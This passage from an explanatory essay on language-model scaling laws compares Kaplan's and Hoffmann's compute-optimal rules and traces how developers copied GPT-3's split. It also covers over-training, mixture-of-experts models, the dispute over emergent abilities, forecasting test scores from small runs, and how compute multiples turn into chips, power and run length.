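DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. It also passed the 63.4 per cent that a panel of 73 forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4.

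DeepMind also changed the algorithm that updates the parameters, the mix of training text and, slightly, the tokenizer, so some of the gap may come from those changes. Training on four times as much text also raised the chance that test material appeared in Chinchilla's training data, as Hoffmann's team warned. And DeepMind had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, a gain that large from a model a quarter of the size is hard to explain without the change in how compute was divided between model size and data.

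### Two laws and two kinds of plan

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. On that result, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Under Hoffmann's rule, the same developer should increase both by a factor of 3.2.

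The gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. With a hundred times GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model of about 5 trillion parameters trained on about 1 trillion tokens. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's rule gives 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. A developer following Kaplan would worry mostly about fitting the model into the memory of thousands of chips, while one following Hoffmann would worry about finding enough good text.

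### Into the mistake

The table lists the largest dense models whose sizes Hoffmann's team compared, followed by LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Microsoft and NVIDIA built MT-NLG together, and Google built LaMDA. The last column estimates each model's training compute as a multiple of what a compute-optimal run would have needed to reach the same loss. The estimates rely on the refitted formula and the six-operation rule, so they are only a rough guide for models with other tokenizers and training text.

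| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 | 2021 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 2022 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 1.0 |
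| LLaMA | 2023 | 65 | 1,400 | 22 | 1.0 |

The scaling law clearly led OpenAI to the mistake. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had relied on Kaplan's analysis in training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. The evidence for the rivals is less direct. Hoffmann's team attributed the common figure of 300 billion tokens to both Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training set-up, and those two influences are hard to separate.

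MT-NLG used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Scaling up GPT-3's split between parameters and tokens with Kaplan's exponents gives 364 billion parameters and 393 billion tokens for that much compute. Microsoft and NVIDIA chose 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, so they used more compute than OpenAI but less text. This comparison assumes that OpenAI split GPT-3's compute as Kaplan's law advised, which the GPT-3 paper suggests but does not establish. DeepMind trained every model in the Gopher family, from 44 million parameters up, on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done for all eight sizes of GPT-3. Using the same amount of text for every size makes the models easy to compare, but it doesn't follow either law's allocation of compute.

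The developers' own accounts also point to imitation. AI21 Labs' *Jurassic-1 Technical Details and Evaluation* describes the company's models as inspired by OpenAI's work on GPT-3, and the largest is within 2 per cent of GPT-3's size. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, explain that the gains from ever larger models compelled them to continue the trend, which they illustrate with a chart of model sizes over time. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the Gopher paper, cite Kaplan's power law but present GPT-3 as the demonstration that the law's predicted gains were real.

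A shortage of text does not explain why DeepMind trained Gopher on only about 300 billion tokens, close to what its rivals used. DeepMind had a collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens, used 12.8 per cent of it for Gopher, and a few months later took Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection. Text was a more plausible limit for OpenAI, which had assembled about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3. By the refitted formula, the best split of GPT-3's compute would have been about 53 billion parameters and nearly a trillion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to collect twice as much text or repeat some of it. Microsoft and NVIDIA had a smaller collection, about 339 billion tokens, but they seem to have gathered as much text as they planned to use. They processed only two monthly snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl, aiming for about 150 billion tokens, while OpenAI had drawn on 41.

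Hardware explains the mistake even less, because its limits pushed developers towards smaller models. Gopher's parameters and the optimiser's working data took up 2.5 tebibytes (about 2.7 terabytes), and each core of DeepMind's chips had 16 gibibytes of memory. MT-NLG needed over 10 terabytes, and each copy of the model had to be spread across 280 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. The companies did a great deal of engineering to train models that were too large for their compute budgets. Kaplan's team had already observed that hardware limits tended to make researchers train smaller models for longer than was optimal under the team's scaling law.

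Any of the rivals could have found the mistake with a small test. Hoffmann's team compared the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.3 per cent of GPT-3's compute, and the model size recommended by their rule clearly beat the size recommended by Kaplan's. If a rival ran such a test before 2022, it did not build a model based on the result. So the shared error is good evidence that rivals took their plans from the same public source, but much weaker evidence that they were forecasting with the same curve. Most of them seem to have picked up Kaplan's mistake by copying GPT-3.

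### Out of it again

Other developers soon adopted the correction. Less than a year after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, Meta trained LLaMA with the same number of tokens as Chinchilla and nearly the same number of parameters. AI21 Labs told Stanford researchers that it built Jurassic-2 from a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, four times the figure for Jurassic-1 (Stanford CRFM, *AI21 Labs*, 2024). Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, credit the Chinchilla paper with starting a trend towards smaller models and more text. OpenAI, which made the original mistake, did not disclose GPT-4's size or token count, so outsiders cannot say exactly when it corrected the mistake.

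LLaMA looks almost as much like a copy of Chinchilla as Jurassic-1 looks like a copy of GPT-3, so rivals may have copied the correction just as they may have copied the mistake. By 2024, though, Meta was measuring the split for itself, and its forecast for Llama 3 works out at about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite teams at Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek that found, as Hoffmann's had, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The DeepSeek team also found that cleaner text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. After 2022, rivals shared a method and a rough proportion, but each could get a different ratio from its own data.

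Publishing the correction also helped DeepMind's competitors. If the last column of the table is about right, a better split was as good as having 1.6 to 2.9 times the compute for anyone then building a model of the GPT-3 type. DeepMind could have kept this advantage to itself for a while, but it published the rule within four months of the Gopher paper. Any difference in efficiency between DeepMind and a rival that read about the rule then lasted only until the rival trained another model.

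### Why OpenAI's split was off

Pearce and Song traced much of the error to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count, which had looked like good practice because it gave a cleaner fit. The table is a tiny share of a large model, but Kaplan's smallest models consisted mostly of embeddings. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion outside it has only about 1.05 billion. The second model is a thousand times the size of the first on Kaplan's count, but less than two hundred times its size when all parameters are included. The best model size therefore seemed to rise with compute much faster than it does.

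To check, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula, restricted them to the range of model sizes Kaplan's team had used, and counted parameters as Kaplan's team had. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's set-up as closely as they could, reproduced its result, and then removed its faults one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

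| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | Parameters bought by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

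The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to account for the size of its training steps. The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and leaving it out of the count misses up to 90 per cent of the operations in the smallest models.

Warm-up is the opening stretch of a training run, in which the learning rate climbs gradually to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, that was at least as long as the best run would have been, so they needed extra text just to finish warming up. This made the need for text appear to grow only slowly as compute rose. Kaplan's team also processed over 500,000 tokens between parameter updates, so small models trained with little compute received only a few hundred updates.

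Hoffmann's team had suspected that one fault was learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of a run. Porian and colleagues found that decay made little difference. After fixing the other faults, they got Hoffmann's exponent without it.

All of these faults affect small models most, and none of them shows up as a poor fit to the data. Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's mistaken line fitted the measurements almost perfectly. A rival that faithfully repeated Kaplan's experiments would therefore have confirmed the wrong answer. Training models of several billion parameters, as DeepMind did, gave a much better chance of finding the right one. Kaplan's formula for the loss may still have an advantage over Hoffmann's, because it lets the effect of extra text depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines that feature with Hoffmann's exponents, and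 in one large set of runs its error when extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the error from Hoffmann's formula.

### Smaller models and more text than the law advises

Hoffmann's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer also has to pay to run the model afterwards. Each token that a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model takes less compute to run. Loss changes little near the optimum, so a developer can train a somewhat smaller model to the same loss with only modestly more compute. By the refitted formula, a 40-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss if trained on 2.9 trillion tokens, about 72 per parameter. Training would take 18 per cent more compute, and running the model would take 43 per cent less. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 1.8 trillion tokens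 of use.

Shrinking the model further increases the compute needed to match Chinchilla's loss. A 20-billion-parameter model would need about 16 trillion tokens and 3.3 times Chinchilla's training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss from limited parameters alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire excess loss.

Researchers call this practice over-training. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common, citing LLaMA. The team trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, varying the ratio from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. When they plotted excess loss against compute on logarithmic axes, each ratio produced a straight line, and the lines were parallel. Over-training therefore raises the loss at a given compute, but further compute still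 reduces it at the same rate, so a developer can work out the increase in advance. The team used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a ratio far above 20 training tokens per parameter as a deliberate choice to make a model cheap to run. The best ratio depends on how much use a developer expects, which published scaling curves can't predict. A company that expects hundreds of millions of users should pick a smaller model than a rival with the same chips and scaling law but few customers. Outsiders may think the two companies disagree about scaling when they actually expect different numbers of customers.

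### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute therefore depends on the active parameters, while the rest take up memory but add few operations. For a given amount of compute, a developer can add parameters without cutting training tokens proportionally.

Hoffmann's formula gives an upper limit on the benefit of keeping some parameters inactive. If only one parameter in eight is active, and idle parameters lower the loss as much as active ones, the developer can plan as if it had eight times the compute for a dense model. By the refitted formula, its model should then have 2.9 times as many parameters in total as the best dense model for its actual compute, and train on 2.8 times as many tokens. It should have about a third as many active parameters as that dense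 model.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is ambiguous when only some of a model's parameters are active for each token. Marin's model has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. For this model, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token implies about a trillion training tokens, which is 8 per total parameter or 65 per active parameter.

Idle parameters are probably worth less than this upper limit assumes. Li and colleagues describe an early scaling law from Clark's group at DeepMind that predicts the loss of such models from the size of the equivalent dense model and the number of experts. Beyond a certain point, adding experts helped less and less. But Clark's group had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's group had, and Hoffmann's team warned that this might understate the benefit of adding experts.

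## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a lower loss requires, but customers pay for what a model can do. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most abilities affect only a small part of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The model's chance of giving the correct token rises from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, but this improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.0005, a fortieth of the random variation between runs that Kaplan's team estimated.

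Rival developers who agree on the predicted loss of a planned run may still disagree about what the model will be able to do, or about when a given ability will first appear. Whether they can forecast an ability as accurately as loss depends partly on the ability and partly on how researchers score it.

### What OpenAI could and could not forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI did forecast one ability, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how the company made the prediction from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the prediction before training ended, using only information from before training began. The formula resembles a scaling law for loss. The average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems equals α·C⁻ᵏ, where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants.

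As an invented example, suppose a small model typically passes a problem 10 per cent of the time, so that −log(pass rate) is 2.30. If k = 0.20, a thousand times the compute multiplies that figure by 0.25, to 0.58, which is a pass rate of 56 per cent. If k = 0.18, the forecast pass rate is 51 per cent. An error of 0.02 in the exponent can change a forecast of a test score by several points, even though it changes a forecast of total loss by less than 1 per cent.

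OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The omission is the more important limitation because small models solve the hardest problems too rarely for anyone to measure their pass rates. The method therefore works only on problems that every model in the series solves at least occasionally. It could forecast how much more reliable GPT-4 would be at things small models could sometimes do, but not whether it would solve problems they always failed.

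Some trends were misleading even where OpenAI could measure them. Researchers had collected tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge from a bet's expected value whether a person was right to take it. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model is then given a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value, such as one with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $50, which the player happens to win. The bet loses $85 on average, so the right answer is no, but a model that has picked up the pattern in the examples will answer yes. Larger models had been doing worse on the task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a developer extrapolating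 from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues had warned of such surprises a year before GPT-4, comparing the problem to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion model got 80 per cent. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, with no sign of the point where addition would start to work.

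Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at about 10²³, five times as much. These thresholds are rough because each family had only a few sizes, but a rival could not simply have used OpenAI's results to predict when its own models would gain the ability.

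In the other case, OpenAI misjudged its own result, even though it had also written the scaling law. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be the model's design or the way it learned to predict text, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without those changes, which showed that the ability needed only more scale.

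Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, its chance of getting that token right is e^(−ℓ). If it must get all five tokens of an answer right to score, its chance of scoring is that number to the fifth power, assuming for simplicity that the tokens are independent. In the table, the loss halves at each step, as it would under a power law if the developer multiplied the model's size by the same factor each time.

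| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.500 | 61% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.250 | 78% | 1.1 | 29% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.063 | 94% | 0.3 | 73% |

A plot of the last column shows an ability rising abruptly from almost nothing, even though a plot of the third column shows steady progress from the start. A short test exaggerates the jump, because a model that is right 0.7 per cent of the time will often score zero on 100 questions.

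Schaeffer's group checked this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps became smooth improvement when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of marking it right or wrong. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the probability a model gives to each option.

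Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance. That supports Schaeffer's view, but they pointed out that it couldn't be used to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

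Later work partly supports both sides. Much of the apparent abruptness came from testing too few models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, noted that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden jump. With many more models, they saw smooth S-shaped curves on tasks that Wei's group had classed as emergent. They also used weaker models to predict how well stronger ones, such as GPT-4, would do on multi-step computer tasks. The prediction relied on the stronger models' scores on other tests, so a developer could not have made it for a model it had yet to train.

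But some jumps persist under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text and compared their losses with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous score.

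A loss threshold would be useful for forecasting, but the value of 2.2 is specific to one company's text, tokenizer and model design. A rival with a different tokenizer would have to find its own threshold, and the only sure way to do that is to train a model that crosses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and in the losses on individual examples.

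Smoothness matters less for planning than the dispute suggests. In the table above, the score follows exactly from the loss per token, but a developer can use that relationship to predict the score only after thinking to test the task, measuring the loss on its answers in several small models and fitting a curve. Developers can do this for addition, but not for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli's group argued that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to give the model the right input.

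Multiple-choice tests raise a further difficulty, because the way they are scored weakens the link between results and compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 tests through five families of models. On a typical test, the log-probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the answer options, only about 40 per cent of the questions still tracked compute as closely. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link again.

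This happens because the probabilities of the wrong options change too. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.03, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, but it still gets the question wrong. The Brier score, which had worked in 2023 as a remedy for jumps in ability, did little to make results on individual questions predictable. To predict them, a developer would need to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

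### Predicting test scores from small runs

Averaging over many tests makes abilities much easier to predict. Using the testbed they had built to study over-training, Gadre and colleagues found that the average error rate on 17 tests falls with the loss according to the formula error = ε − k·e^(−γL), where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They fitted the curve to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 20 times the compute. The table shows how far the predictions were off, as a percentage of the model's true error rate, for models trained on three collections of web text.

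| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

The method predicts the average almost exactly but misses on single tests by as much as 82 per cent. The average is more regular because the irregularities of single tests largely cancel out, but it also covers only selected tests. Gadre's team started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model of about 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. Like OpenAI's omission of the hardest programming problems, this rule removes most of the tests on which a sudden gain might come later. The team reports that adding such tests did not overturn the results, though none of its models was large enough to do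 well on the hard ones.

Forecasting the average test score also took about eleven times as much compute as forecasting the loss, with runs totalling 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁹. When the researchers dropped the largest model from the fit, the error in the forecast of the RedPajama average grew from 0.05 per cent to more than 10 per cent. OpenAI likewise forecast the coding test score using models trained with up to ten times the compute of those it used to forecast loss.

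*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores on all 46 of Gadre's tests against the loss. Only 18, or 39 per cent, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to read, or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

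Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of another group that had used many of the same tests and some of the same training text. On a test of common sense, one group's models improved smoothly, while the other's improved and then got worse, perhaps because the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answers. Two companies could therefore run what they believed was the same test on similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether scale helps. However, all these models were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better measurement methods may remove some of the problem.

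Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. At Apple, they trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, without predicting the loss first, using −log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ, where C is compute and A and α differ for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. OpenAI had used nearly the same equation for GPT-4's pass rate.

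The curves, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about 2 percentage points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on a test of mathematical word problems. When the team instead predicted the loss first and then converted it into scores, the curves often fitted the small models better, but the forecasts were about three times worse because the conversion magnified errors in the predicted loss. Meta had used a two-step forecast like this for Llama 3. Predicting loss may therefore not be the best way to forecast abilities, which weakens the case that published loss curves gave rivals a way to do so.

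The Apple group's forecasts hold only under conditions that a rival might not share. A second set of models, trained on C4 alone, did no better than guessing on code and mathematics because C4 contained too little of either. The group also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit, and it reports that extrapolation is reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by test. Most importantly, the group tested base models, whereas customers use models that have had further training.

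### The best score at each compute budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gathers scores for about 7,000 versions of openly available models, most of which had been trained further after pretraining, and estimates the pretraining compute behind each. For each of six tests, it fits an S-shaped curve to the score that 2 per cent of models should exceed at each level of compute. The curve estimates the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute if it handles the rest of the training well. The table gives the estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute.

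| Test | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Less well at first |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | No, the scores kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Yes |
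| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42% | Yes |

Zhang's group tested whether the curves lasted by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's. On four tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. Mathematics was the clear exception. For models of 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on the mathematics test rose from 3 per cent in the earliest period to 94 per cent in the latest, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. These figures hold model size constant but not compute, so longer training may account for part of the gain. Improvements in further training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, probably account for much of the rest.

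The study also suggests that base models' scores are an unreliable guide. Some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute, but the best scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. More compute seems to raise what a developer can eventually get out of a model, even when the base model's scores do not yet reflect it.

A public curve like this comes closer to being a shared guide to abilities than any published scaling law for loss. But Zhang's group checked each curve only within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered. A curve can therefore show a company how well a model should do at a scale others have already reached, which helps companies that are catching up much more than the company building the world's largest model.

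### What a developer could plan on

Average scores are probably predictable enough to justify a budget. A general-purpose model makes money across many tasks, so a developer deciding whether to spend ten times as much on the next one mainly needs to know that the gains will be broad. Published forecasts support the expectation of broad gains, but they cover only tests on which small models already do somewhat well, they use one training recipe throughout, and most extrapolate only 7 to 20 times beyond the largest training run used in the fit.

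The last limit favours companies already near the frontier. If forecasting average scores takes a training run with a twentieth of the final compute, a model on the scale of Llama 3, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, needs a run of about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times GPT-3's compute. Leading developers have models of that size from the previous generation. A newcomer with the same published papers would have to pay to train one first.

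An average is much less useful for planning a product that depends on one ability, especially if that ability requires many steps in a row. The arithmetic behind Schaeffer's table also applies here. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get each one right, a model that is 98 per cent reliable per step completes 36 per cent of the tasks, and one that is 99 per cent reliable completes 61 per cent. A forecast that is off by one point, half the average error in the Apple study, can therefore be wrong about whether the product is worth selling.

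Predicted loss is an even worse guide to when models will learn a particular skill. GPT-3 and LaMDA needed amounts of compute that differed by a factor of five to learn arithmetic. If two companies' models differed that much, and each company's compute grew fourfold a year, one company's models would gain the skill about 14 months after the other's, even if they were otherwise on the same schedule. Rivals with the same loss curve could therefore have expected broadly better models at similar times without expecting the same abilities.

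Once one company releases a model with a new ability, though, its rivals know that the ability is possible and, if the company discloses the model's size, roughly how large a model had it. After PaLM, competitors knew that a model of GPT-3's general design could pass Word in Context. They learn such things from the finished model and its test results, and would do so even if no one had published a scaling law.

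## How developers turned the curve into plans and budgets

OpenAI has set its compute budgets by multiples. Its engineers describe each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in training compute, a convention the company roughly followed until GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-3's training run used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4's probably used about 2 × 10²⁵, or 67 times as much. On the same pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI instead concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the intermediate model before it.

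Small increases in compute achieve little, which is why the multiples are so large. The table uses curve A from the earlier worked example.

| Compute, as a multiple of the last run | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 1.970 |
| 10 | 0.212 | 1.912 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.850 |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.03, not much more than the 0.02 by which identical runs can differ by chance.

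Executives usually describe the gain in terms of tasks. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, gives the illustration of a $1 million model that solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model that solves 60 per cent. A month later, *Three Observations* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the same idea more generally. It states that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same improvement.

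Spending ten times as much for each improvement of the same size makes sense only if each is worth far more than the last. Altman claims that it is, because the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and he concludes that there is no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. If the next model costs ten times as much as the current one, a developer should build it if customers will pay 15 times as much for it, but not if they will pay only five times as much. The published scaling laws cover the cost but not the value, and Altman's company depended on investors believing his estimate of the value. A more cautious rival could accept the same forecast of the model's loss and still choose a much smaller training run.

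### From a multiple to chips, data and months

Once a developer has picked a multiple, much of the planning is arithmetic. A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. Llama 3's largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 72 days, so each chip averaged about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 38 per cent of its peak. The cluster needed 27 megawatts, or about 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and supporting equipment.

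The table shows three ways to carry out a run ten times as large with the same chips at the same efficiency.

| Length of run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 72 days | 160,000 | 272 megawatts |
| 144 days | 80,000 | 136 megawatts |
| 270 days | 43,000 | 73 megawatts |

All three take about 276 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that similar chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the cost of the run at roughly $415 million to $830 million. By Hoffmann's rule, starting from Meta's forecast for Llama 3, the developer would need a dense model of about 1.3 trillion parameters and some 52 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, so the developer could find enough, though its quality would be a separate problem.

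The 270-day run needs the fewest chips, but a long run commits the developer to the methods and hardware it had at the start. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can finish by a fixed date, and progress in algorithms and chips multiplies what its money buys by r each year. If it trains for the last T years before the date, its effective compute is proportional to T × r⁻ᵀ, which is greatest when T = 1/ln r. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve about threefold and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This makes r about 4.05, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A developer with a year left would get about 6 per cent more effective compute by waiting three and a half months and then training for the rest of the year than by starting at once.

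Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest sensible training run is also 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020 and would reach the limit in about 2027. Longer runs had supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers will need more chips to keep up the same growth. A company with a smaller cluster also cannot make up the difference by training past the limit. If its rival already trains for close to nine months, a company with half the chips will end up with about half the compute, even if both have read the same scaling papers.

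### Budgets that grow every year

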